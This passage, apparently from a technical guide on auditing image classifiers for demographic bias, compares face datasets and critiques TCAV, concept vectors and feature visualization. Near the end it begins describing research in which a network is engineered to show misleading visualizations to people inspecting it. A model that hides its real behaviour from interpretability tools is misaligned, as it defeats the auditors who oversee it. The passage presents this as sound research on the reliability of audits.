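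Hair length needs its own label because long hair is correlated with being a woman in most image collections. FACET distinguishes coily from curly hair but doesn't record length. An auditor who adds a length label has to choose between visible and stretched length, since coily hair looks much shorter than it is when stretched.

### Three collections compared

| Collection | Size | Main labels | Scarce or absent |
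|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | About 108,000 web photographs | Perceived race (seven groups), gender and age | No labels for skin tone or hair |
| FACET | About 32,000 images of 50,000 people | Perceived skin tone, gender presentation, age, hair type and colour, headscarves | No race label; 95 people labelled non-binary; 458 with coily hair |
| Chicago Face Database, with its India set | 739 people in a controlled setting | Self-reported gender and ethnicity | No Middle Eastern group; all participants listed as male or female |

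FairFace has enough images but would need new labels to separate hair from race. The Chicago Face Database comes closest to providing matched photographs, and the people in it gave consent, as did those in FHIBE, a newer benchmark. But the Chicago database is small, and its 108 Latino participants, men and women combined, are too few to divide much further.

FACET has the most useful labels for hair. It has no race labels because its team doesn't consider race visually salient and because misclassifying people can distress them. Three annotators rated each person's skin tone, but hair type had no such repeat check, and annotators couldn't determine it for 45% of people. Two thirds of the people present as male and a fifth as female. The licence forbids using the annotations for training. Fitting a concept direction involves a small amount of training, so an auditor should ask whether this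 is allowed before doing it, or use FACET only for the held-out test.

Estimates of the number of dark-skinned people in these collections conflict. Matias and colleagues ran their classifier over several face datasets and concluded that none, including FairFace and FACET, has a significant presence of Monk tones 6 to 10. But in FACET's own counts, about a quarter of the tones that annotators assigned fall in that range. The classifier exactly matched FACET's labels only 27% of the time, so the human counts are the better guide for that dataset. For FairFace, which has no skin-tone labels, the classifier's result is weak evidence.

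### One model, two probe sets

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested how much the choice of images matters. They explained the same network, which sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, once using ADE20k (19,733 images) and once using Pascal (10,103 images). People had labelled the objects in both probe sets.

The first step was to name units with NetDissect, which outlines where a unit is active in each image and names the unit after the concept whose labelled regions overlap most with those outlines. NetDissect named 123 units with both ADE20k and Pascal. The two datasets gave very different names to 60 of these units according to the main text, or 69 according to the appendix, which lists every unit. Unit 217, for example, was "toilet" with ADE20k and "hair" with Pascal.

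Only 7 of the 69 units passed the method's threshold for both names, so few of them seem to have two names because they respond to several concepts. Many of the names were poor fits to begin with. The threshold is an overlap of only 4%, and unit 217 scored 4.9% for toilet and 5.5% for hair. An auditor with only the Pascal images might have reported it as a hair unit.

Ramaswamy and colleagues then fitted two concept activation vectors for each of 32 concepts, one on ADE20k and one on Pascal. Each vector worked well on its own dataset. On average, a random image with the concept scored higher than one without it about 92% of the time for ADE20k and 88% for Pascal. But the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08. Two random directions in a layer of 512 units, like this one, typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.04 of zero, so the pairs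 were barely more alike than chance.

Two vectors with a low cosine can still detect nearly the same thing, because units in a real layer are often correlated. If two units always have the same activation, for example, the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0 but give identical readings on every image. Running each vector on the other set's images tests for this. If accuracy holds up, the low cosine is mostly harmless, but if it drops sharply, at least one of the vectors depends on something peculiar to its own images.

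Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's. Ramaswamy and colleagues explained the class "corn field" through its most important concepts, which included "dog" only when they used Pascal. Pascal's bedroom images tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, while ADE20k's show the whole room.

They advise choosing probe images that resemble the model's training images. To check the resemblance, they suggest retraining only the network's last layer on the probe images and measuring how well it reproduces the network's original predictions. Accuracy was 75.7% with ADE20k and 63.7% with Pascal, so ADE20k was the closer match. But if the training images contain almost no coily hair, probe images with the same mix will contain almost none either. For an audit of skew, it makes more sense to match the training images' style, such as cropping, resolution and type of camera, and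 to balance the groups.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that many concepts are harder to detect than the classes they are supposed to explain. The median score for how well a classifier ranks true examples first was 7.6% for concepts and 37.5% for scene classes. "Bathroom", for example, was easier to detect than "toilet", "shower" or "bathtub". If a model likewise detects "nurse" more easily than "scrubs", it probably does not recognise nurses by their scrubs.

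In a study with 125 online participants, people looked at a photograph, ticked the concepts they saw and guessed which of four scenes the model had chosen. Those given a list of 8 concepts found 71.7% of the ones present, while those given 32 found 56.8% and took more than twice as long. Participants with 8 concepts predicted the model's answer 64.8% of the time. Another group saw ten example photographs for each scene instead and was right 60.0% of the time. With about 25 people in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance. Most participants preferred explanations with 8 to 32 concepts. An audit report that lists hundreds of concepts for the label "doctor" will probably be too long for readers to follow, and a few example photographs may help them almost as much as a short list of concepts.

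The study covers scenes and objects, not faces. Cropped portraits look more alike than kitchens and corn fields do, so directions for hair may agree better across collections. But face collections differ in camera, country and dress, which could reduce agreement. An auditor can find out which is true for her own model by fitting a direction on each of two collections and testing it on the other collection's images.

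### Synthetic and edited faces

Editing a photograph can, in principle, change one attribute while keeping the face and background the same, which helps isolate effects that would be hard to isolate with ordinary photographs. Thong and colleagues edited skin colour by passing 30,000 celebrity portraits through an image generator and shifting its internal representation of each face. When they made the skin lighter, the accuracy of Amazon's gender classifier on men fell from 94.8% to 90.7%. When they made it redder, the accuracy of Microsoft's smile detector on unsmiling people fell from 80.8% to 69.8%.

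But the edit relies on a learned concept too, so any skew in the labels used to learn it ends up in the edited faces. Thong and colleagues found the direction for skin tone by training a classifier on labelled portraits, applying it to 500,000 generated faces and fitting a boundary to its most confident predictions. When they used the existing label "pale" instead, the edit changed hue as well as lightness.

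Generators also make unintended changes. Even reconstructing a portrait without editing it could alter the background or the direction of the gaze. Thong and colleagues therefore compared each edited face with its unedited reconstruction rather than the original photograph. This cancels the errors both versions share, but not the side effects of the edit itself.

Fully synthetic faces reproduce the gaps in the generator's training images. In FFHQ, 4.7% of faces have dark, yellowish skin, and two generators trained on it produced such skin in 4.8% and 4.6% of their faces. A generator trained on few examples of tight coils may draw them badly, so a hair detector that misses them may be correctly rejecting hair that doesn't look like tight coils. Results from edited pairs are most convincing when a set of matched real photographs, even a small one, shows the same effect.

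### Documenting the probe images

With a good record, another auditor can rebuild the probe set or work out how it might have produced the result. The record should include:

- a one-sentence definition of the concept, with a ruling on borderline cases such as braids, wigs and hair under a scarf
- the source, licence and consent terms of the images, and whether any training-data records list the same photographs
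- the number of people, not just images, for every combination of texture, length, skin tone and gender, including the empty ones
- the same counts for the counterexamples, and any remaining differences in pose, lighting, camera, background or cropping
- the label system, whether race and gender are perceived or self-reported, and where the annotators live
- the number of ratings per image, how often annotators agreed exactly, and how many images they couldn't judge
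- confirmation that nobody appears in both the fitting and the held-out images
- for synthetic or edited faces, the generator, its training images, and the results on unedited reconstructions
- the accuracy of the direction on a second collection, and its cosine similarity with a direction fitted there

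## Testing a named concept with activation vectors

Once the probe images are ready, an auditor can test whether a concept affects a particular output, for example whether moving a classifier's activations towards "female" raises its score for "nurse". The best-known method is Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. It needs access to the model's activations and gradients but no retraining, and the concept doesn't have to be one of the model's labels.

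### From example images to a score

The auditor picks a layer and collects its activations for examples of the concept and for random images. For "curly", Kim and colleagues suggest pictures of hairstyles and textures, and in some of their tests 30 pictures from a search engine were enough. The auditor then trains a linear probe to tell the two sets apart. With weights $v$ and a constant $c$, the probe assigns an image with activations $h$ to the concept when $v \cdot h + c > 0$. The vector $v$ is perpendicular to the probe's boundary between the two sets and points towards the concept examples. Scaled to length 1, it is the concept activation vector (CAV). If the probe does poorly on held-out images, the auditor should stop, because the direction doesn't represent the concept.

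The next step brings in the model's output. Let $s_k(h)$ be the score for class $k$ that the rest of the network computes from the activations. Its gradient $\nabla s_k(h)$ lists how fast the score rises as each unit's activation increases. The sensitivity of image $x$ to the concept is the directional derivative,

$$S_k(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{s_k(h + \epsilon v) - s_k(h)}{\epsilon} = \nabla s_k(h) \cdot v.$$

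Suppose a layer has two units, the gradient for one photograph is (0.5, −0.1), and the CAV is (0.6, 0.8). The sensitivity is $0.5 \times 0.6 - 0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.22$, which is positive, so a small step towards the concept would raise the class score for this photograph.

The gradient usually varies from image to image, so the auditor repeats the calculation for every image $x$ in the class, $X_k$. The TCAV score is the share with a positive sensitivity:

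$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S_k(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}.$$

If 140 of 200 photographs of nurses have a positive sensitivity to "female", the score is 0.70. A score near 1 means the concept almost always raises the class score, a score near 0 means it almost always lowers it, and a score near 0.5 means it has no consistent effect.

Any two sets of images will produce a CAV, even two random ones. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with new random images each time. A two-sided t-test then checks whether the average score differs from 0.5. For $R$ runs with average $\bar{T}$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the test statistic is

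$$t = \frac{\bar{T} - 0.5}{\sigma / \sqrt{R}}.$$

They also apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. An auditor who tries ten concepts in five layers on four classes runs 200 tests, so she needs a p-value below 0.05/200, or 0.00025.

The method needs only a number to differentiate, so it works on CLIP even though CLIP has no fixed classes. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, used the similarity between an image and the sentence "a photo of a zebra" as that number. The same approach would work with "a photo of a nurse".

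### The original demographic findings

Kim and colleagues tested two widely used image classifiers, GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1) and Inception V3. Many results were as one would hope, with "red" mattering for fire engines and "striped" for zebras. But a concept for a particular race mattered for "ping-pong ball", and "female" was highly relevant to "apron". The networks had not been trained to predict race or gender labels.

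The concept images came from an image search engine and existing collections, including ImageNet and the face photographs in Labeled Faces in the Wild. Kim and colleagues don't mention matching the demographic examples on clothing, hair or background. So the apron result shows that, in photographs of aprons, a small step along a direction fitted to pictures of women raised the "apron" score. It doesn't show that the network mislabels women as aprons more often than it does men, or that changing only a person's gender would change the label. The ping-pong result has a little more support, because an earlier study had noticed the same association by looking at examples.

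In the paper's one test against a known answer, Kim and colleagues trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption printed on each. The captions were always correct for one network and wrong to varying degrees for the others. The researchers then removed the captions to see how much each network had relied on the picture itself. The TCAV scores closely matched the results. This is good evidence that the method works when two concepts are easy to separate, but gender and hair length are much harder to separate than a caption and a cucumber.

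### A high score for a concept the model ignores

Suppose one unit in a layer has an activation of 1 for long hair and 0 for short hair, and another has an activation of 0.6 for women and 0 for men. The score for "hairdresser" rises by 3 when the hair unit's activation rises by 1, and the gender unit does not affect the score. The gradient is therefore (3, 0) for every image, so the model uses only hair length.

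The auditor fits a CAV for "female" with photographs of women as examples and photographs of men as counterexamples. In this invented collection, 90% of the women and 10% of the men have long hair. Subtracting the average activations gives

$$v_{\text{female}} = (0.9 - 0.1,\;\; 0.6 - 0) = (0.8,\; 0.6),$$

which already has length 1. A CAV for "long hair", fitted on equal numbers of women and men, is (1, 0). The cosine similarity between the two CAVs is 0.8. The sensitivity to "female" is

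$$(3, 0) \cdot (0.8, 0.6) = 2.4$$

for every image, so the TCAV score is 1, the highest possible. The auditor would report that the model relies heavily on gender, although changing the gender unit has no effect on the score at all.

The significance test can't detect this mistake. New photographs from the same collection would give nearly the same direction, so the score would be 1 in every run.

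An auditor can detect this with held-out photographs of long-haired men and short-haired women. A long-haired man gets a reading of 0.8 on the "female" direction and a short-haired woman gets $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$, which shows that the direction follows hair more than gender. Kim and colleagues used a similar check, sorting new pictures by their similarity to a CAV. When they sorted pictures of stripes by a CAV for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes.

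In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) produced this kind of failure in trained networks. They generated pictures of coloured, textured shapes and defined a class of striped triangles. "Red" got a high score for that class when triangles were the only red shapes in the training images, but not when colour and shape varied independently. The network classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles correctly, which Nicolson and colleagues take as a sign that it wasn't using red. They are probably right, but since every red shape was a triangle, a network could rely on red a little without making any mistakes. Recolouring the triangles would be a stricter test.

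A result in *E-TCAV* (Aslam, Chattha and colleagues, 2026) may have the same problem. They trained classifiers to sort celebrity portraits into blond and not blond, and "necktie" scored close to 1 for the class "not blond". They treat this as correct because 99.35% of the blond people in the collection wear no tie. But they chose the example images only by whether the person wore a tie, and people in ties are mostly men. The networks may have learned to associate male faces with "not blond", in which case the tie could be irrelevant.

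### How far relative and matched examples help

A relative CAV separates two concepts, for example brown hair and black hair, instead of separating one concept from random images. Kim and colleagues introduced it for concepts that overlap. It removes whatever the two sets of images have in common, such as the presence of a face.

The CAV in the hairdresser example is already relative, since the counterexamples are men, but it still fails because hair length differs between the two sets and so remains part of the direction. A relative CAV also makes the score harder to interpret. A high score for coily hair relative to straight hair could mean that coily hair raises the class score or that straight hair lowers it. Ordinary CAVs can have the same ambiguity. Nicolson and colleagues found that the direction for red pointed partly away from blue and green, so a CAV for one racial group may partly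 measure the absence of the others.

Matching the examples on hair length works better. If half the women and half the men have long hair, subtracting the averages gives (0, 0.6), which scales to (0, 1). The sensitivity is then 0, which is correct. If the match is slightly off, with long hair on 52% of the women and 50% of the men, the difference is (0.02, 0.6), and after scaling it to length 1 the sensitivity is about 0.1 for every image. The false effect has shrunk from 2.4 to 0.1, but the TCAV score is still 1 because it depends only on the sign of each sensitivity, so an auditor who looks only at the score would conclude that matching made no difference.

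Instead of matching, an auditor could subtract the long-hair direction from the "female" direction. In the example, this correctly removes the hair component and leaves the gender unit. But the method depends on a CAV that captures only long hair. If most of the long-haired people in the auditor's examples are women, the CAV also contains gender, and subtracting it could hide a real gender effect.

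Neither remedy can separate concepts that the model has merged. Nicolson and colleagues trained another network on images where red and triangle always appeared together, and the CAVs for the two concepts were then almost as similar as repeated CAVs for a single concept. A model trained on images where only women had long hair might likewise use one direction for both "long hair" and "woman". Asking which of the two the model relies on in that layer would then make no sense, but the auditor could still test it on images of long-haired men.

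### Effect size and unstable scores

Even with the score of 0.70 in the nurse example, the average effect could be in the opposite direction. If the 140 positive sensitivities are all 0.01 and the 60 negative ones are all −1, the average is about −0.29. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their score ignores magnitude and say that other measures are possible. An auditor can report the average sensitivity and its spread next to the score. To interpret the average, she can compare it with the average sensitivity to a concept that ought to matter, such as scrubs for "nurse".

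Counting signs also makes the score unstable. Wenkmann and Garreau warn that an auditor might get 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. They proved that, under mild conditions, the variance of a CAV falls in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random images. Experiments on images, text, tables and vision-language models were consistent with this. But the variance of the TCAV score often stopped falling. They attribute this to images with a sensitivity close to zero, where even a tiny change in the CAV can flip the sign.

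They recommend splitting the random images over many runs and averaging the scores, since averaging $R$ independent runs divides the variance by $R$. In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) disagree. Each run then has fewer images, so its CAV is noisier, and the noise pulls the average score towards 0.5. They would fit one CAV on all the images and replace each yes-or-no vote with a graded one,

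$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{S_k(x)}{\tau(x)}\right),$$

where $\tau(x)$ is the standard deviation that noise in the CAV causes in that image's sensitivity, and $\Phi$ gives the area under the standard bell curve to the left of a value. A sensitivity of zero counts as 0.5, and one that is two standard deviations above zero counts as about 0.98. Under their assumptions the result is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive. With a gentler curve, they can match the average from many runs with no larger variance.

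The graded vote is more elegant, but it still doesn't measure the size of an effect. With enough images, $\tau$ becomes very small, and the sensitivity of 0.1 from a slight mismatch in hair length would again score close to 1. Both papers address random error, but entanglement is a systematic error, which more images or runs only make more consistent.

### Robust CAVs and a stricter test

*Robust Semantic Interpretability*, by Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), makes two changes to TCAV. The method takes a real step along the CAV instead of using the gradient, and records the change in the probability $p_k$ of class $k$:

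$$p_k(h + \alpha v) - p_k(h).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the length of the step, which they set to 10. A change in probability is easier to interpret than a gradient, and it reflects any curvature in the later layers. But a long step may produce activations that no real photograph would.

To test this, Pfau and colleagues trained a network on lymph-node images in which they had raised the contrast of the cancerous tissue, so the network could use contrast as a shortcut. They then changed the contrast of each test image by 3% and measured how much the prediction changed. Given two images, the robust method correctly identified the one with the larger effect 92% of the time. TCAV's sensitivities were correct 45% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, but 70% of the time in a deeper layer. On pictures of clothes with altered textures, the robust method was correct 64% of the time and TCAV 53%.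 TCAV was designed to describe whole classes, so these results are mainly evidence against using it to explain single images.

The second change matters more for an audit. The t-test asks whether the average score differs from 0.5, and with 500 runs almost any difference is significant. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, an average of 0.53 gives

$$t = \frac{0.03}{0.2/\sqrt{500}} \approx 3.4,$$

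which is significant at the 0.1% level although 0.53 means practically nothing. Pfau and colleagues use a permutation test instead. They shuffle the concept labels among the example images, fit a CAV to the shuffled labels and compute its score, and repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of these meaningless CAVs whose scores are at least as far from 0.5 as the real one.

They tried both tests on pairs that should be unrelated, such as textures and great white sharks, or colours and aprons. TCAV with its t-test found a significant effect every time. The robust method found one in 5% to 13% of cases before correction for multiple tests, and in none after. For the sharks, using the robust method's step with the t-test gave 93% false positives, while using TCAV's sensitivities with the permutation test gave 60%. The network may use the colour of aprons, so some of these effects may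 be real. Still, if every colour passes the test for "apron" in GoogLeNet, "female" passing it too is weak evidence of gender bias.

Neither change deals with entanglement. In the hairdresser example, a step along the "female" direction also changes the hair unit's activation, so the probability really would rise.

### Disagreement between layers

An auditor can fit a CAV in any layer, and the choice of layer may determine the result. Nicolson and colleagues found a network in which crosses appeared to raise a class score in one layer and lower it in the next, although both layers encoded shape well. They tested 16 concepts on six classes in a ResNet-50, checking in each layer whether the score for each concept and class was above or below that of random CAVs. The layers split evenly in only 2.1% of cases, but in 14% at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest.

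In the last layers, the score also changes for a purely mathematical reason. Aslam and colleagues prove that if the rest of the network is linear, so that $s_k(h) = w \cdot h + b$, the gradient is $w$ for every image. The sensitivity is then always $w \cdot v$, so the score can only be 0 or 1. In their test of neckties, 30 runs with a standard classifier on the last convolutional block of an Inception V3 network gave a mean score of 0.533 and a standard deviation of 0.507, which is what 16 scores of 1 and 14 scores of 0 would give. The runs disagreed about every image, but someone who saw only the mean would think that about half the images were sensitive to ties.

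Kim and colleagues reported that the signal linking race to ping-pong balls grew stronger in layers closer to the output. Pfau and colleagues also saw scores become more extreme towards the output in their own experiments, and they think this happens because less non-linear computation remains after those layers. The stronger signal for race could therefore be partly an artefact.

In the layer before a linear output, no concept would be significant under the permutation test, not even hair length in the hairdresser example. Shuffled CAVs, like real ones, score exactly 0 or 1 in that layer, so a real concept's score can never be more extreme than theirs. Comparing average sensitivities instead of counts avoids this problem.

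A CAV can also depend on position in the image. In a convolutional layer, it has separate weights for each position, and Nicolson and colleagues were able to make different CAVs for stripes on the left and stripes on the right. A hair direction fitted on centred portraits may give most of its weight to the area around the head, and work poorly when the person stands at the edge of a group. Nicolson and colleagues suggest adding up the size of the weights at each position, which would show where the weight is concentrated. It is also safest to choose several layers before seeing any scores and report the scores for all of them.

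### When the classifier finds the wrong direction

A direction can separate two sets of images well and still describe the concept poorly. Suppose one unit's activation is the photograph's brightness, plus 1 if the hair is coily, and another unit's activation is the brightness alone. A classifier can detect coily hair perfectly by subtracting the second activation from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). Suppose also that the class score depends only on the second unit, with a gradient of (0, 1). Coily hair then has no effect on the score, because it changes only the first unit. But the sensitivity is negative for every image, so TCAV wrongly indicates that coily hair lowers the score.

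Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) analyse this problem in *Navigating Neural Space*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR. Their replacement, the pattern-based CAV, finds how the activations change when the concept is present, instead of how best to detect it. With yes-or-no labels this comes down to subtracting averages:

$$v_{\text{pattern}} = \bar{h}_{\text{with}} - \bar{h}_{\text{without}}.$$

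If the two sets are equally bright on average, the result in the example is (1, 0), and the sensitivity is correctly 0.

To find the true direction, Pahde and colleagues inserted a concept into an image, such as a timestamp in a skin-lesion photograph or extra brightness in a hand X-ray, and measured how the activations changed. In all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG16 network, pattern-based CAVs were closer to the true direction than a standard classifier's, though the classifier was better at telling the images apart. They also trained networks on cartoon birds whose class depended on a single body part, so they knew the right TCAV score was far from 0.5. Only the pattern-based CAVs gave the most extreme possible score in two of the three networks, while every method did in the third.

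More accurate directions also helped repair a model. When Pahde and colleagues retrained VGG16 to be less sensitive to the timestamp direction, its accuracy on images that all had timestamps rose from 28% to 69% with the pattern-based CAV, but only to 36% or 37% with the two best-known kinds of classifier. The advantage nearly disappeared on a vision transformer, where accuracy was 73% with the pattern-based CAV and 72% with the better classifier. This seriously limits the finding, because many image encoders in current use are transformers.

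Subtracting averages has a worse drawback for demographic concepts. In the hairdresser example, it keeps hair length in the vector, whereas a classifier could have relied on the gender unit alone. The cartoon birds didn't have this problem because all the parts that didn't define the class were random. Pahde and colleagues leave correlated concepts to future work. Pattern-based CAVs are therefore a good choice only when the auditor has matched her examples carefully. Fitting both kinds takes little extra work, and if they give opposite signs for an effect, she shouldn't report either result without further tests.

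### Skin tone and dermatology

Most TCAV studies in dermatology have tested clinical signs, though the field seems a natural place to test for skin tone. *On Interpretability of Deep Learning based Skin Lesion Classifiers* (2020) applied the method to features that doctors look for under magnification. Nicolson and colleagues tried similar concepts on a melanoma classifier, but often could not train accurate concept classifiers, which is the first step of the method. With random images as counterexamples, these classifiers were right only 50% to 65% of the time. Using lesions that lacked the feature raised this to between 60% and 75%. Classifiers for rulers and dark corners, which have nothing to do with disease, reached 80% to 90%. A TCAV score for a medical concept may therefore be based on a much poorer direction than a score for a ruler.

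The concept labels can also depend on skin tone. In *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned*, Li, Bigliardi-Qi and colleagues (2026) examined SkinCon, a widely used set of dermatology images with concept labels. Within the same disease, annotators marked erythema (redness) far less often on dark skin, with an odds ratio of 0.17. At that ratio, if they marked it in half of the images of light skin, they would mark it in about 15% of the images of dark skin. They marked dark patches more often on dark skin, with an odds ratio of 6.2. Li and colleagues then trained a model to predict these concepts, and it reproduced the same pattern on new images.

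They didn't test TCAV, but a CAV for erythema fitted on these labels would probably have the same fault. Its examples would mostly show light skin, and some of its counterexamples would show redness on dark skin that the annotators had missed. The direction would then partly measure light skin, so a high "erythema" score could reflect skin tone. A model trained on the same labels would seem to confirm the result, because it would miss the same cases.

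An auditor can check this by fitting the CAV on light and dark skin separately and testing each direction on the other group. She would need enough images of dark skin, newly labelled by people who can recognise redness on it. Common collections may not have enough. According to *Exploring the Impact of Skin Color on Skin Lesion Segmentation* (2026), most cases in the widely used HAM collection are Fitzpatrick types 1 and 2, which leaves little statistical power for tests on darker skin.

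## Reading single units through synthesized and real images

TCAV tests a concept that the auditor has already named. To find out what a unit responds to without naming a concept first, she can synthesize an image that strongly activates the unit or find real images that do. She then has to interpret the images, and could easily mistake a picture of a light-skinned person for proof that the unit fails on everyone else.

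### Synthesizing an image for one unit

Feature visualization works like training, except that the program adjusts the image and leaves the weights alone. It starts from random noise, calculates how each pixel affects the unit's activation, changes all the pixels slightly to raise that activation, and repeats. If $s(x)$ is the activation for image $x$, the program is looking for

$$x^* = \arg\max_x\,\big[\,s(x) - \lambda R(x)\,\big],$$

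where the regularizer $R$ is a penalty on unnatural images and $\lambda$ sets its strength. The target can be a single neuron, the average of a whole channel, or a direction such as a CAV.

Without a penalty, optimizing an image to activate a unit produces mostly noise, which *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) describes as fine, meaningless patterns that activate the unit strongly but don't occur in real life. Blurring the image at each step or penalizing differences between neighbouring pixels reduces the noise, but it also suppresses real edges, so it could make tightly coiled hair hard to draw. Another remedy is to shift, rotate or rescale the image at random before each step, which favours patterns that still activate the unit after small changes. The most realistic pictures come from a learned prior, which is a model of what real images look like, but then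 it may be unclear what came from the network and what from the prior. *Feature Visualization* also adapts the optimization to the colour correlations in the training images, which could influence the skin colour in a picture.

Every regularizer acts as an assumption about which images are likely. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* that maximizing $s(x) - \lambda R(x)$ finds the peak of a distribution proportional to $\exp(s(x) - \lambda R(x))$, so the penalty works like a prior proportional to $\exp(-\lambda R(x))$. Suppose this prior makes each light-skinned face ten times as likely as its dark-skinned counterpart. The penalty is then larger for the dark-skinned face by $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$. If the unit's activation is 10 for the light-skinned face and 12 for the dark-skinned one, the dark-skinned face scores only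 9.7 after the extra penalty, so the synthesized face will be light-skinned even though the unit responds more strongly to dark skin.

### What a light-skinned face can mean

Even with a prior that favours neither group, a synthesized image is hard to interpret because optimization keeps only the strongest stimulus it finds. A unit with an activation of 10.0 for light-skinned faces and 9.9 for dark-skinned ones would get a light-skinned image, but so would a unit with activations of 10 and 0. Because the image shows only one strong stimulus under one prior, it is a good reason to test the unit on different skin tones but can't replace that test.

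Synthesizing several different images for a unit can reveal more about what it detects than synthesizing one. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert add a term to the objective that rewards the images in a set for differing from each other. For one InceptionV1 unit, the single image suggested that it detected the tops of dogs' heads. The varied set included images without eyes, which suggested fur texture instead, and the real images that activated the unit included a spoon with a similar texture and colour. But the extra term can also introduce unrelated details, so a change of skin tone within such a set doesn't necessarily come from the unit.

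Inspecting the real images that most strongly activate a unit avoids artificial patterns, but the result depends on the collection. If 90% of the faces in a collection have light skin and the unit's response does not depend on skin tone, the chance that the top nine images all show light skin is $0.9^9$, or about 39%. Real images also contain whatever usually accompanies the unit's target. If the straight-haired people in a collection mostly sat for studio portraits, the top images for a studio-lighting unit and a straight-hair unit could look much the same. Synthesis can separate the two because it can produce hair without the studio.

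### When a generator supplies the face

A face generator produces clear pictures of people, but it can show a person even when a unit has nothing to do with people. One set of visualizations covers a late layer of an InceptionV1 network trained on CelebA, a large collection of celebrity portraits. Each channel has two images, one optimized pixel by pixel and one optimized among the outputs of the face generator StyleGAN2. If a channel responds to a plain backdrop, the pixel version can be an abstract pattern, but the StyleGAN2 version will still be a portrait, with skin and hair that come mostly from the generator. The standard face version of StyleGAN2 was trained on FFHQ, the portrait collection in which Thong and colleagues found few faces with dark, yellowish skin. Traits that appear in both images are therefore better evidence about the channel than traits that appear only in the portrait.

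Zhou and colleagues replace the single best image with a sample. Their method, EnergyDPS, guides a diffusion model, a type of image generator that turns noise into a picture step by step, towards images that activate the chosen unit. If $p(x)$ is the generator's ordinary distribution and $\beta$ is the strength of the guidance, the target distribution is

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}.$$

They did not study skin tone, but the formula suggests a way to do so. It implies that

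$$\frac{q(\text{dark})}{q(\text{light})} = \frac{p(\text{dark})}{p(\text{light})} \times \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta s(x)} \mid \text{dark}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta s(x)} \mid \text{light}\big]}.$$

If the unit responds equally to both groups, the last fraction is 1 and the sample has the same mix of skin tones as the generator's ordinary output. If 90% of the guided faces have light skin, the auditor should therefore generate faces without guidance and count how many of those have light skin. If that is also 90%, the sample gives no evidence that the unit responds more strongly to light skin. The same comparison is a rough check for StyleGAN2.

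In a blind test on 100 internal features of DINOv3, a recent vision model, four people rated how clearly each set of pictures showed a shared concept, on a scale from 1 to 4. EnergyDPS averaged 2.92, compared with 1.92 and 1.95 for two earlier methods. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their method is slow and that its prior may hide unnatural patterns that the model responds to.

### Pictures that borrow from real photographs

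*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts a synthetic image to match the activations of real images, rather than maximizing activation. To visualize a class, it uses about 50 random training images of that class as references; for an inner unit, it uses the image patches that activate the unit most. It sorts each channel's activations for every reference from low to high, averages the sorted lists, and adjusts the synthetic image until its sorted activations match the average. For inner units, it also weights the activations by their estimated relevance to the target.

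VITAL's pictures are much easier to recognise than those from earlier methods. For a ResNet-50 classifier, CLIP identified the class in 66.6% of VITAL's pictures, compared with 12.9% for MACO, an earlier method, and 69.1% for real photographs. In a study with 58 participants, people rated VITAL's pictures higher than those from older methods, and their own descriptions of VITAL's pictures came closer to the correct class.

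But demographic skew in the reference images carries over to the synthesized image. If 45 of the 50 references show light-skinned people, the synthesized face will probably have light skin even if the unit responds equally to all skin tones. A test in the supplement to *VITAL* shows how hard it can be to notice poor references. With the most heavily corrupted references, CLIP recognised only 47.3% of the synthesized images, yet ResNet-50 still classified 99.9% of them correctly. Checking an image with the network it is supposed to explain therefore gives no warning. Participants also had little confidence in the images of inner units, and most hair detectors would be inner units.

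*DEXTER* (2025) also steers a generator, using text prompts. It searches for words that make Stable Diffusion produce images that score high for a chosen class. A VLM captions 50 of these images and then uses the captions to write a report on the classifier's biases. To test the method, Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues trained one age classifier on equal numbers of men and women, and another on data with too many men in one age group and too many women in the other. People rated the reports about 4 out of 5 on average. However, the raters already knew what the biases were, so the score doesn't show that someone could have discovered them from the reports.

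A second experiment gives stronger evidence that the words are useful. Carnemolla and colleagues used them to find neglected groups in CelebA, where few of the people labelled blond are men, and retrained a hair-colour classifier to do better on those groups. Accuracy on the worst group was 91.3%, compared with 47.7% after ordinary training and 90.0% for a method that had the true group labels. However, the prompts can only capture what words can describe, and Stable Diffusion has its own demographic defaults. Carnemolla and colleagues checked that the search still worked with misleading starting words, such as "lion" for a tiger class, but this may not rule out subtler influences such as a default skin tone.

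### Does the network treat these pictures like photographs?

A developer can build a network that produces false visualizations. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, started with two InceptionV1 units, one that responds to feathers, with activation $F$, and one that responds to doughnuts, with activation $D$. They added a small classifier whose output $E$ is 1 for photographs and 0 for synthetic images, including the noise that optimization starts from. With a large constant $k$, the new unit's activation is

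$$A = \max(0,\; D - kE) + \max\big(0,\; F - k(1 - E)\big).$$

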